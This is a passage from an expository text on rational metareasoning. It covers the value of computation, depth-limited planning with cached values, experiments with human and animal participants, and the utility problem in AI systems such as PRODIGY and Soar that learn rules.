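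People may avoid this waste. In *Modeling choice and reaction time during arbitrary visuomotor learning*, Viejo, Khamassi and colleagues (2015) studied people learning which of five finger movements went with each of three colored circles. They responded quickly at first, slowed down as they had more errors to remember, and sped up again once they had found the answers. The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices and reaction times, including one with a selection rule adapted from Keramati and colleagues. For most people, a different model fit best. Its agent consults memories of past trials one by one and combines them with cached values.

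### Planning as a series of noisy simulations

The paper *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* describes two ways around the difficulty of computing the value of information. A model can assume that planning gives perfect information, or it can use an approximation. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Chersi (2013), in *The Mixed Instrumental Controller*, took the second course. Their agent scores each of two actions by a simple ratio,

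$$\text{VoI}(a) = \frac{C_a}{|Q_a - Q_b| + \epsilon},$$

where $C_a$ is the uncertainty of the action's cached value, $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ are the two cached values, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold, the agent runs several mental simulations of the action. The more uncertain the cached value, the more simulations it runs. When uncertainty is low, it simulates only one step and uses a cached value for the rest.

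The agent treats the simulated rewards as if they were noisy observations and uses them to revise the cached value for the present choice. With $N$ simulations whose results are $O_1, \dots, O_N$, the revised value is

$$Q_a' = \frac{Q_a + C_a \sum_i O_i}{1 + C_a N}.$$

Suppose the key has a cached value of 10 with an uncertainty of 2, and the agent knows about the new locks. The ratio is about $2/2 = 1$, above the threshold of 0.5 that Pezzulo and colleagues use. Six simulations that each return 0 reduce the value to $10/(1 + 2 \times 6)$, or about 0.8, and the agent takes the long way round. In Keramati and colleagues' model, a planned value instead replaces the cached one completely.

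Pezzulo and colleagues tested their agent in a maze with two successive left-or-right turns. When the only reward was 5 units at one end, the agent stopped simulating after some practice. Making the reward five times more variable delayed this but did not prevent it, because one route was still clearly better. When the best route on the left offered 3 units and the best on the right offered 5, the agent stopped simulating if rewards were steady but never stopped if they were variable. Moving a reward halfway through the trials made the agent start simulating again, then gradually stop.

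This resembles activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation. When a rat pauses at a junction, hippocampal cells that normally fire at places along each path fire in sequence, as if the rat were running down one path and then the other. These sequences disappear with practice.

The ratio is a cruder measure than the VPI. When two options have exactly equal cached values, the ratio is enormous however small the uncertainty, whereas the VPI shrinks with the uncertainty. The threshold is also fixed, so an agent deliberates as long in a rich environment as in a poor one. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that a better model would weigh benefits and drawbacks more fully.

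Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, still weigh the benefit of planning against the time it takes, but drop the assumption of perfect information, which they call very strong. Their agent considers planning one step at a time. If the next reward is certain and everything after it still depends on a cached value with variance $\sigma^2$, looking one step further leaves a variance of $\gamma^2\sigma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount rate. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, one step removes a little under 10% of the variance. The agent compares the time needed for that step with the improvement it expects from that step alone. As its cached values become more accurate with training, it stops searching earlier, so control passes gradually from planning to habit.

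## Calculating what one more computation is worth

An agent that plans one step at a time must decide after each step whether to take another. The general theory of such decisions is rational metareasoning, which treats each computation as an action that uses time or other resources and has an expected benefit. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when J. E. Matheson adapted it from earlier work on the economic value of information, and credits I. J. Good with independently proposing its use to control search in chess programs. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a theory of how to choose whole sequences of computations.

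### The metalevel decision process

Hay and colleagues describe deliberation with the same states, actions and rewards that describe an agent's dealings with the world. A state is what the agent currently believes about the value of each action. From there it can perform a computation, which changes its beliefs at a cost, or stop and take the action that now looks best. The best result it can expect from belief $b$ is

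$$V(b) = \max\Bigl\{\max_a \mu_a(b),\ \max_c\bigl(\mathbb{E}[V(b')] - \text{cost}(c)\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

where $\mu_a(b)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, and $b'$ is what the agent will believe after computation $c$. The agent can't know the result of a computation in advance, so it averages over the possibilities. The value of computation is the expected gain from performing $c$ and then continuing as well as possible, compared with stopping now:

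$$\text{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}[V(b')] - \text{cost}(c) - \max_a \mu_a(b).$$

*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) shows that the agent should stop exactly when no available computation has a positive value. If the agent's initial beliefs are its cached values, using the cache means stopping at once. Keramati and colleagues' rule is the special case in which the agent considers a single computation that gives perfect information.

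A computation can be informative and still be worth very little. Suppose two routes differ in value by 0.01 and the agent has no idea which is better. A computation that identifies the better route would remove all uncertainty about which to take, but it would improve the choice by only 0.005 on average. Tuisov proves that choosing the most informative computation may give an agent an arbitrarily small fraction of the available benefit. The variance rule has the same weakness.

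The expected benefit of a computation, before subtracting its cost, is never negative, because the agent can ignore the result. (*Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) reports that this assumption fails for agents built on language models.) The benefit also can't exceed the value of perfect information. Hay and colleagues use this limit to show that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Early in training, the value of perfect information about the key was 0.79. If each computation costs 0.05, the best policy would perform fewer than 16 on average.

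On a particular occasion, though, the agent could perform any number of computations. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either a third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent simulates the uncertain action twice and gets one success and one failure. This returns its beliefs to where they started, so if simulating was worthwhile before, it is worthwhile again. If the results keep cancelling out like this, even an ideal agent will use more computation than the decision is worth.

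### Why agents have to approximate

Calculating the value of computation exactly requires considering every belief the agent could reach. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) studied planning in a branching tree where each place hides a reward of 1 or −1 and each computation reveals one reward. A tree three steps deep has 15 places. The reward at each place can be unknown, 1 or −1, so there are $3^{15}$ possible beliefs, about 14 million. One more step gives 31 places and about $6 \times 10^{14}$ beliefs. The researchers computed the best policy for trees up to three steps deep, but not for deeper ones, which would have taken well over six hours.

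In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues consider an agent that must keep choosing between thinking and acting while the world changes around it, like a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. They prove that finding the best policy for such an agent is at most polynomially harder than the planning problem itself, meaning that the time required grows no faster than some fixed power of the planning time. But it is still harder than planning, and setting up the calculation may require running the planner to the end, when the agent no longer has to decide whether to keep planning. The agent would also have to know in advance how each step of thinking will change the state of its planner.

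### Looking one computation ahead

The simplest approximation, called the myopic value of computation, is to value each computation as if it were the last. For an action that doesn't currently look best, this is the average amount by which the computation would raise that action's estimated value above the current best action's, counting zero when it stays below, minus a penalty for computing.

To see how this can fail, suppose the agent is certain that the key route is worth 10 and estimates that the other route is worth 8. It has time for at most two computations about the other route, each equally likely to raise or lower the estimate by 1.5. Each computation takes a sixth of a second, in which the agent could have earned 0.05 units at its usual rate of 0.3 units per second.

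One computation would leave the estimate at 9.5 or 6.5. The agent would fetch the key either way, so the computation would not improve its choice, and its myopic value is −0.05. A myopic agent therefore stops immediately and uses its cached values.

But if the estimate rises to 9.5, a second computation will take it to 11 or back to 8. At 11 the agent switches routes and gains 1. A sensible plan is therefore to perform one computation, and a second only if the first raises the estimate. Under this plan the agent gains 1 a quarter of the time and performs 1.5 computations on average, so the true value of the first computation is $0.25 - 1.5 \times 0.05 = 0.175$.

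Hay and colleagues prove that the myopic policy may stop computing too early but never too late, because whenever a computation is worth doing by the myopic measure, it is also worth doing by the exact one. Callaway and colleagues add that the myopic policy is optimal if each computation improves the choice by less than the one before. The example doesn't meet this condition, since the first computation brings no improvement by itself and the second may bring a lot.

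The approximation can still be useful. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, called it untenable in general but used it in an Othello program that soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines that cannot affect the result. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, improved the program by letting it consider one reply to a move at a time instead of all of them. The improved program performs the computation with the highest net value until no computation has a positive net value, then moves. Against an alpha-beta search six moves deep, it won 6 of 8 games and examined about one-sixtieth as many positions (76,371 against 4,640,323). Eight games are too few to establish much about playing strength, and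 the position counts do not include the time the program spent choosing what to examine.

### Considering one action at a time

Hay and colleagues' "blinkered" policy corrects much of the myopia. It evaluates any number of further computations about a single action, holding the estimates for the other actions fixed. In the example only one route is uncertain, so it gives the correct value of 0.175. In general its estimate lies between the myopic value and the true one. It leaves out the possibility that an unfavorable result for one route would make another worth examining.

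The blinkered policy solves only one small problem per action, so the work grows in proportion to the number of actions. In a test with 25 actions, each succeeding with an unknown probability, it did better than every other method tried. The myopic policy soon got stuck in positions where no single computation could change its choice.

The best action to think about also depends on the alternatives. In another of Hay and colleagues' examples, one action is worth −1.5 or 1.5, a second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and finding out either value reduces the agent's total reward by 0.2. If a third action is worth −2, the agent's net gain is 0.05 if it examines the first action first and about 0.01 if it starts with the second. If the third action is worth 1, the net gain is 0.14 starting with the first action and 0.2 starting with the second. The agent therefore can't choose correctly in both cases by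 scoring each action only on its own cached value and uncertainty.

### Learning what a computation is worth

Callaway and colleagues had their agent learn to estimate the value of computation from quantities that are easier to calculate. Before costs, the benefit of a computation lies somewhere between its myopic benefit, $\text{VOI}_1$, and the value of perfect information, VPI. Their estimate is a weighted mixture,

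$$\widehat{\text{VOC}} = w_1\,\text{VOI}_1 + w_2\,\text{VPI} + w_3\,\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}} - w_4\,\text{cost},$$

where $\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}}$ is the value of perfect information about only those facts that bear on the computation. The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, to allow for the cost of later computations. The agent finds good weights by trying many combinations on practice problems. In the key example, the myopic benefit is 0 and completing both computations would be worth 0.25. Putting all the weight on VPI and setting $w_4$ to 1.5 gives the correct answer, 0.175.

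The researchers compared this method with others on two kinds of problem. In one, the agent simulated two to five actions and then chose one. In the other, it planned a path through a tree two to six steps deep. The score is the average reward minus a penalty for computing. In the planning task, this score is divided by the number of steps.

| Method | Choosing an action | Planning a path |
|---|---|---|
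| Best possible | 0.660 | too slow to compute for deep trees |
| Learned mixture | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| One action at a time | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Computing as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The blinkered policy does slightly better than the learned mixture at choosing among actions. An adapted version does worse at planning, where one reward can affect the value of several paths. Computing as much as possible leads to large losses, so performance depends heavily on knowing when to stop.

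Considering only the next computation did the most harm when the penalty for computing was small. In another task, where the agent had to predict one of two outcomes, Callaway and colleagues fitted a similar mixture to the exact value of computation. VPI received more weight than the myopic benefit when the penalty was 0.001 per computation, but the myopic benefit received all the weight when it was 0.1. When the penalty is so high that a second computation is rarely worthwhile, an agent loses little by considering only the next one.

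These scores leave out the time spent on metareasoning, so the researchers ran another simulation that included it. In it, an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. Each weather simulation concerns one city and takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The learned mixture took a few milliseconds to choose each simulation and led to better decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities. The advantage should shrink as the simulations get faster. The method also scales badly, since the time needed to calculate VPI exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) notes that researchers have since applied value-of-computation objectives to language-model reasoning.

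### Choosing what to simulate in a search tree

Many game-playing programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many partly random continuations. UCT, a common method for choosing what to simulate, favors moves that have done well so far and adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Hay and colleagues object that this method was designed for choices with real gains and losses. Simulating a move that looks bad does no harm, and it may be the best way to learn that the move is better than it seems. UCT also has no rule for when to stop simulating.

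A modified version of a strong Go program chose the first move of each simulation by its estimated value of information and used UCT for the rest. It also stopped early when further simulations seemed worth too little, saving them for later turns. On a small 9×9 board, with 10,000 simulations per turn, it won up to 64% of games against the original program.

This program still used the value of information only for the immediate move. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, extend the calculation to later moves, which requires an assumption about how much thinking the agent will do on the way. In their example, one room contains two boxes of money and another contains five, and you can enter one room and open one box. Suppose each box is equally likely to hold any amount from 0 to 1. Both rooms are worth 0.5 if you must choose a box blindly (the static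 value), but if you can peek into the boxes first, the room with two is worth 2/3 and the room with five is worth 5/6 (the dynamic value).

An agent that will do some, but not unlimited, thinking later should value an action somewhere between what it would be worth with no further thinking and what it would be worth with unlimited thinking. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) gives the example of a chess player who avoids a complicated move because there won't be time to think through what follows.

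Sezener and Dayan's program runs whichever simulation is expected to raise the value of the best action most. It can therefore assign value to a simulation that improves a later choice without changing the first one. For the key agent, that might mean learning which door to open after fetching the key. They tested the program on trees with 128 uncertain end points and at most 128 simulations. The static version beat every alternative when the end points had related values, and tied with Bayes UCT when the values were unrelated. In peg solitaire, the static version was best when simulations were few, and the dynamic version matched the best alternative when there were many. Sezener and Dayan's main reservation is that their calculations may take a lot of computation, and so be worthwhile only when each simulation does too.

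### Bounded optimality and resource-rational analysis

All of these methods have to spend computation on choosing computations. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, therefore propose judging the agent's whole program instead of its individual decisions. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is the best one that its machine can run:

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E)$$

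Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V$ is how well the agent can be expected to do with program $l$ in environment $E$. A chess program that always finds the right move but takes $10^{50}$ times too long fails this test, while a program that often relies on cached values may pass it.

The agent with the key could run one of two programs. The first always fetches the key. The second spends 1 second, losing 0.3, to work out whether the key still opens the rooms, and takes the long way round if it does not. If the locks have changed on a fraction $p$ of days, the second program gains $8p$ on average by avoiding wasted trips. It is better only if $8p$ exceeds 0.3, meaning the locks have changed on more than about one day in 27. If changes are rarer, always fetching the key is better, even though the key will sometimes be useless.

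Psychologists use a similar idea to explain human thinking. Lieder and Griffiths (2019), in *Resource-rational analysis*, start from the problem that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given observation. They propose to narrow the possibilities by assuming that people make the best use of limited computational resources. Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, score a strategy $h$ in environment $e$ by

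$$\text{RR}(h,e) = \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{total}} \mid h,e] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[N \mid h,e],$$

where $R_{\text{total}}$ is the reward earned, $N$ is the number of planning operations and $\lambda$ is the cost of each. By this standard, a roundabout solution can be a good one. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, points out that any Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but only with the help of a gigantic stored table. The fastest human solvers take around 50, using methods that fit in a short booklet.

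One objection is that a suitable choice of $\lambda$ could make any behavior look rational: a high value if the agent stops thinking early, a low one if it continues. A single choice is indeed weak evidence. In the example with two computations, stopping at once is consistent with any $\lambda$ above about 0.17, and continuing is consistent with any $\lambda$ below that.

But the same cost must also fit the agent's other choices. If the other route's estimate started at 7.5 instead of 8, computing would be worthwhile only at a cost below about 0.08. So no fixed cost can explain an agent that computes at 7.5 but not at 8, or one that keeps computing after the estimate has fallen to 6.5, since its one remaining computation cannot change the choice.

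Experimenters can also set part of the cost. In the task that Consul and colleagues use, people see a map of hidden rewards and pay a known fee for each one they uncover before choosing a path. The fee does not include the mental effort of deciding where to click, so some of the cost remains unknown. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes measuring the benefit of computation separately in AI models, by randomly varying how much computation a model may use on the same problem and observing how often it succeeds. The resulting curve would show how much more computation improves the success rate, regardless of how much the model or a person values that improvement.

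## Choosing how far to plan and where cached values enter

An agent that stops planning after a few steps still has to put some value on the situation it has reached. It can read that value from its cache. Suppose it simulates $k$ steps, with rewards $r_0$ to $r_{k-1}$, and ends in state $s_k$. The value of the first action is then

$$Q_k(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{k-1} + \gamma^k \max_{a'} Q_{\text{cache}}(s_k,a')\Bigr]$$

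where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the ways the simulated steps might turn out, and the agent picks the best action at each of them. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this method plan-until-habit. An agent with $k=0$ simulates nothing and uses the cached value of the action itself. As $k$ grows, the cached term counts for less and the result approaches that of full planning. An agent can stop anywhere between these two extremes. Game-playing programs do so when they use a trained network to score the positions where their search ends, and some economists model households that plan only a few periods ahead.

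### How errors change with depth

Suppose the agent's model of the world is exact, but each cached value may be wrong by up to $e$. An agent that plans one step values an action at the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the best cached value in the next state. Since the model is exact, the only error comes from the cached values. The best of several values that are each wrong by at most $e$ is also wrong by at most $e$, and discounting multiplies this by $\gamma$. Planning one step therefore cuts the largest possible error from $e$ to $\gamma e$, and planning $k$ steps cuts it to $\gamma^k e$. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and $e = 5$, the largest possible error is 3.6 with 3 steps of planning and 1.7 with 10.

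This error shrinks only because later rewards count for less. For a more patient agent, with a discount rate of 0.99, an error of 5 still contributes 4.5 at depth 10.

However, an error in a state's cached value has no effect if the agent simulates past that state. For example, without discounting, if the agent that has heard about the new locks looks one step ahead, it stops with the key in hand and uses the cached value of trying the doors, which is 10, so it still values fetching the key at 10. If it looks two steps ahead, it simulates the doors failing to open and values fetching the key at 0, the correct value.

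The model may be wrong too. Let $m$ be the most by which it can misjudge the value of an action in a single step, whether it gets the reward wrong or the next state. Each step then adds an error of up to $m$, and the largest possible error at depth $k$ is

$$\gamma^k e + m\,(1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1}) = \frac{m}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^k\Bigl(e - \frac{m}{1-\gamma}\Bigr).$$

Planning deeper lowers this limit only if $m$ is less than $(1-\gamma)e$. With a discount rate of 0.9 and a cached error of 5, the threshold is 0.5:

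| Model error per step | Depth 0 | Depth 3 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

If accuracy were all that mattered and $m$ were the same at every step, the agent would do best to plan either as deeply as it can or not at all. An intermediate depth makes sense if the agent knows less about distant situations than about near ones, so that the first few steps help and later ones do harm. It can also make sense because planning takes time. With an exact model and four actions in every state, each extra step quadruples the number of action sequences to search, but the first step reduces the largest possible error by 0.5 and the tenth by only 0.19.

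### People planning partway

Most earlier tasks with people were too short to show whether anyone plans partway and then uses cached values, so Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues designed one with three stages. At the first stage, people chose between two images, each of which led to one of two second-stage states 70% of the time and to the other 30%. There they chose between two more images, each of which led to one of four final states 70% of the time and to another 30%. Only one final state held a reward, which stayed there for about five trials and then moved at random to one of the other three.

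Each final state was easiest to reach from one particular second-stage state, and could be reached from the other only by a rare transition. After a reward, agents that plan to different depths should therefore make different first choices on the next trial:

| Transitions on the rewarded trial | Cached values only | One step, then cached values | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| common, common | repeat | repeat | repeat |
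| common, rare | repeat | repeat | switch |
| rare, common | repeat | switch | switch |
| rare, rare | repeat | switch | repeat |

An agent that uses only cached values repeats the actions that came before the reward. An agent that plans one step tries to return to the second-stage state it passed through, because the cached value of its choice there has risen. An agent that plans two steps tries to reach the final state that held the reward.

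The researchers gave 15 people 2 seconds for each response and another 15 people 700 milliseconds. Both groups showed the pattern of full planning, but it was weaker in the hurried group. The hurried group also showed the one-step pattern after both rewarded and unrewarded trials, while the slower group showed it clearly only after unrewarded ones. When Keramati and colleagues fitted mixtures of the three strategies to the first-stage choices, the best mixture for both groups combined full planning with one-step planning and left out pure caching. One-step planning had more weight in the hurried group. (In a later review, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe the hurried group as purely model-free, which does not match these fits.)

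The experiment is also evidence against the idea that people ignore everything beyond the point where they stop planning. Rewards came only at the final stage, so someone who planned one step and valued everything after it at zero would have had no preference between the first two images.

The results are good evidence that people can combine planning and caching within a single evaluation, but weaker evidence about what sets the depth of planning. All 30 participants were students at London universities, aged 20 to 30. The hurried group's one-step pattern was stronger than the slower group's only after rewarded trials. The hurried group also did 500 trials and the slower group 350, so extra practice may have contributed to the difference. Because the experimenters imposed the time limits, the study cannot show whether people who set their own pace would weigh another step of planning against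 the time it takes.

### Choosing goals by their cached value

An agent can also use cached values before planning begins, to choose what to plan for. Outside the laboratory, an agent has far too many possible goals to evaluate each one by planning. Kool and colleagues give the example of a journalist, for whom getting interviews is valuable every day. The journalist can rely on a cached value for that goal, but has to plan anew how to reach each person, who might be a president one day and a dissident the next.

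*Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (Cushman and Morris, 2015) tested whether people work this way. On each trial, people chose between two actions drawn from a set of four. Two of the four usually led to a blue state and the other two to a red one. All four had the same small chance of leading to a green state instead. Suppose someone chose an action that usually leads to blue, landed in green and got a reward there. A planner would learn nothing from this about which action to take next, because every action is equally likely to lead to green. A cached value for the action would make the person more likely to repeat it, but no more likely to choose the other action that usually leads to blue.

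In several experiments, people nonetheless became more likely to choose the other action that leads to blue. Apparently, the reward had raised the cached value of aiming for blue, even though they had not reached blue on that trial, and they then used their knowledge of the task to pick an action that leads there.

It is not clear how widely this applies. In the three-stage task, someone who kept aiming for a previously rewarded goal would repeat their first choice after any reward, like an agent with only cached values. Keramati and colleagues point out that their participants did not do this. But other experiments have found people sticking to old goals. In *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*, Sharp, Russek and colleagues (2022) told people on each trial either to collect gold circles, which earned a point, or to avoid black ones, which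 cost a point. Only the circles named in the instruction counted on that trial. People tended to keep avoiding black circles when these no longer counted. The evidence that they also kept collecting gold circles was weaker. A model in which people persisted with an earlier goal explained the choices better than one in which they sometimes forgot the current goal.

Reward can also make a goal easier to pursue without making it hard to give up. In *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) had 86 people judge moving shapes by color, form or direction, with a cue on each trial showing which rule to use. Correct answers earned a reward 85% of the time under one rule and 15% of the time under the other two. After the rewards stopped, people were still slightly faster and more accurate with the rule that had been rewarded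 most often, but the researchers found no reliable sign that people had become worse at switching to the others. The cue set the rule, so the experiment did not test which goal people would choose themselves.

In the dissertation *Habits of thought* (2022), Morris reports that people keep setting goals and thinking of options that have earned rewards before, even when they know those rewards are irrelevant to the present choice. Morris suggests these habits are useful because they limit planning to a few promising paths.

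Something similar may happen in rats. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) describes rats that learned to alternate between two actions that earned different foods. The experimenters stopped delivering food until the rats gave up both actions, then gave them a free portion of the first food. The rats responded with the second action, which had always come next in training, and devaluing the first food did not weaken this effect. But in a related experiment, rats performed an action less vigorously after the food it earned was devalued. Balleine and Dezfouli conclude that a habit selects an action for consideration, and the animal then evaluates the action's outcome before performing it.

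### Planning with learned sequences

A planner can also save computation by treating a sequence of actions as one action. Someone who decides to cross the road doesn't evaluate each glance and step on the way. The agent caches the order of the actions and doesn't need a separate value for each one.

Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, looked for such sequences in 15 people who each completed 270 trials. On each trial, people pressed one of two keys to bring up one of two slot machines. Each key led to its usual machine 70% of the time. They then pressed one of the same two keys to play the machine, with a 0.7 or 0.2 chance of winning money. Each trial had a one-in-seven chance of randomly resetting a key's odds.

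At the first stage, people tended to repeat a key that had led to a win, even if it had brought up a different machine than usual. Researchers usually take this as a sign of cached values, but it could also happen because people treat a sequence of key presses as a single option. Someone who pressed left, then right, and won would then have reason to repeat the whole sequence, whichever machine came up in between.

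The second key press separates the two explanations, because a cached value for pressing right at one machine gives no reason to press right at the other. Yet people often repeated their second key at a different machine, mainly when they had just won, had repeated their first key and were responding in under about 0.44 seconds. After a win, they were also faster when they completed the old sequence than when they broke it. Models in which a planner chooses between single actions and whole sequences fit the data better than models that mix planned and cached values at each step.

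Dezfouli and Balleine concluded that cached values are not needed to explain habits in this task. Their argument depends on every win looking the same, so that someone who runs through a sequence without attending to the machine learns only that the sequence won. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, changed the task so that each final choice earned between −5 and 5 points and the reward screen made clear which choice had earned them. After a good result that followed a rare transition, a planner should now favor the other first action, which is more likely to lead back to that result, even if it is choosing among whole sequences. The 96 people whose data they analyzed still tended to repeat their first action after a good result, whatever the transition. These people also showed both signs of using sequences, so people seem to use both learned sequences and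 cached values for single actions. A second experiment by Morris and Cushman indicates that people choose sequences by planning.

### Finding where the cached value enters

An agent can therefore plan skilfully while relying on cached values to choose its goal or to rate the situations where its planning stops. Finding a clever route to a goal does not show that the agent has worked out whether the goal is still worth reaching.

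Suppose three agents fetch the key after hearing that the locks have changed. The first plans as far as having the key, then uses that state's cached value of 10. The second chooses "have the key" as its goal because that goal has a high cached value, and plans only how to achieve it. The third runs a learned sequence of opening the drawer, taking the key and trying the door. All three make the same mistake, but an experimenter could tell them apart by changing something other than the locks.

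If the experimenter moves the key to another drawer and tells the agents, the first two will go straight to the new drawer. The third will open the old drawer unless something interrupts the sequence, and may then try the door without a key. To tell the first two apart, the experimenter could make the key harder to reach, so that a detour lowers the value of fetching it by 3. The first agent then values fetching the key at $10 - 3 = 7$, which is less than the value of 8 for taking the long way round, so it leaves the key where it is. The second has already settled on its goal, so it finds the easiest detour and fetches the key anyway.

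The experimenter can also measure how many steps ahead an agent plans by changing facts at different distances from the choice. An agent that looks two steps ahead should respond at once to a change in either of those steps, but not to a change in the third. The experimenter must check that the agent knows about each change, because an agent with an outdated model will also fail to respond, however far ahead it plans.

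## Deciding which results are worth caching

An agent can read a value from its cache only if it has already spent effort learning it and memory keeping it. Spreading that cost over later uses is called amortization. Suppose learning and keeping an entry costs $K$, each use saves $c$ in planning, and each use loses $\ell$ on average because the entry is less accurate than planning would be. After $n$ uses, the entry has paid for itself if

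$$n\,(c - \ell) > K.$$

In the example of the key, planning takes 0.3 units per use. If caching the key's value takes 6 units once, and each use of the cached value loses 0.05 units through error, the agent saves 0.25 units per use by caching. It recovers the initial 6 units after 24 uses and gains from every use after that.

Now suppose the agent faces a mixture of tasks. In some of them the key is of little use, and the agent loses 0.6 by relying on the cached value.

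| Share of tasks where the value misleads | Average loss per use | Net gain per use | Uses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.25 | 24 |
| A quarter | 0.1875 | 0.1125 | 54 |
| Two-fifths | 0.27 | 0.03 | 200 |
| Half | 0.325 | −0.025 | caching never pays |

If the cached value misleads in more than about 45% of tasks, the average loss from using it outweighs the computation saved by not planning, so using it more often only adds to the loss. A result is therefore worth caching only if its key often comes up with a similar value.

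### The utility problem

The calculation so far assumes that consulting the cache takes no computation. AI researchers in the 1980s found that it can take a lot. PRODIGY, a program that solved problems by search, learned control rules from its successes and failures about which options to pursue or drop. At each step it had to test these rules against the current situation. As the rules accumulated, testing them could take longer than the search they saved, so learning could make the program slower. Researchers called this the utility problem. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) explain in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* that avoiding it requires the total time saved by applying a rule to exceed the total time spent testing whether it applies.

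These tests also use computation when the rule turns out not to apply. Suppose each check of whether the key's cached value is relevant subtracts 0.02 from the gain, and the value is relevant one time in ten. The checks then subtract an average of 0.2 per use, which reduces the gain from 0.25 to 0.05 and raises the number of uses needed from 24 to 120. If the value were relevant only once in 13 checks, caching it would never be worthwhile.

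PRODIGY's designers responded by measuring how useful each rule was. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, points out that most earlier systems of this kind did not evaluate the benefits of what they learned or the effort of using it. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, describes how PRODIGY did so. It estimated the search effort that each rule saved, subtracted the effort of using the rule, and discarded the rule if the result was negative. It typically kept only about 20% of its rules. With these it solved problems two to three times faster than without learning, in three areas: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs. Selecting rules and rewriting them to be quicker to test were both critical to this result. Zito-Wolf also notes that the measurements can be wrong, because the program may attribute some of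 a good rule's savings to a useless one and so misjudge both.

*Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving* (Minton, 1985) describes an earlier program, MORRIS, that had a simpler rule for what to save. MORRIS saved a plan fragment if it used the fragment often or if the fragment helped with a difficult subproblem. In the formula, either $n$ or $c$ had to be large.

Even a single learned rule can add more computation than it saves. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, studied Soar, a program designed to be capable of general intelligence. When Soar could not select its next step, it worked through a subproblem and stored the result as a new rule, called a chunk. In eight tasks, chunks cut the number of actions Soar needed by a factor of between 5 and 14. Four of the tasks became five to ten times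 faster, but the other four became slower. In the worst case, a magic-square puzzle, Soar learned only five chunks. It needed 6.6 times fewer actions, but each action took 25 times as long, so the whole task took four times as long.

The delay came from matching. For example, a rule might apply if there is a path of three connections from the current position to some other point. To test it, the program may have to try every such path, and if each point has ten connections, there are 1,000 of them. Tambe and colleagues restricted the language in which Soar's rules could be written so that no chunk could need a search like this, but this made some tasks more awkward to describe. Chunks that were slow to match were rare. Among several dozen tasks in the project's history, the researchers found only the four slow ones. But a later paper, *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, observes that several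 other methods of making learned rules efficient cannot guarantee that using a rule will take less computation than solving the original problem again.

Stored action sequences have a similar drawback. *Macro-Operators* (1985) describes a program that learned such sequences, called macros, for puzzles like Rubik's Cube. A planner treats each macro as an additional action, so it has more options to consider at every step. Finkelstein and Markovitch warn in *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle* that this can severely slow the search. For example, a planner with four actions can search all five-step plans by checking $4^5 = 1{,}024$ sequences. If it adds four macros, it has eight options per step. It then checks fewer sequences only if the macros shorten the solution to three steps or fewer ($8^3 = 512$), because four steps would require checking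 $8^4 = 4{,}096$.

How much an entry is worth also depends on what else the agent has stored. *COMPOSER* defines the utility of a new control rule relative to the particular planner that adopts it. If two rules eliminate the same dead ends, either may be worth having, but adding the second only adds the computation needed to test it. An agent therefore can't always choose well what to cache by scoring each entry on its own.

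### Which subgoals are worth keeping

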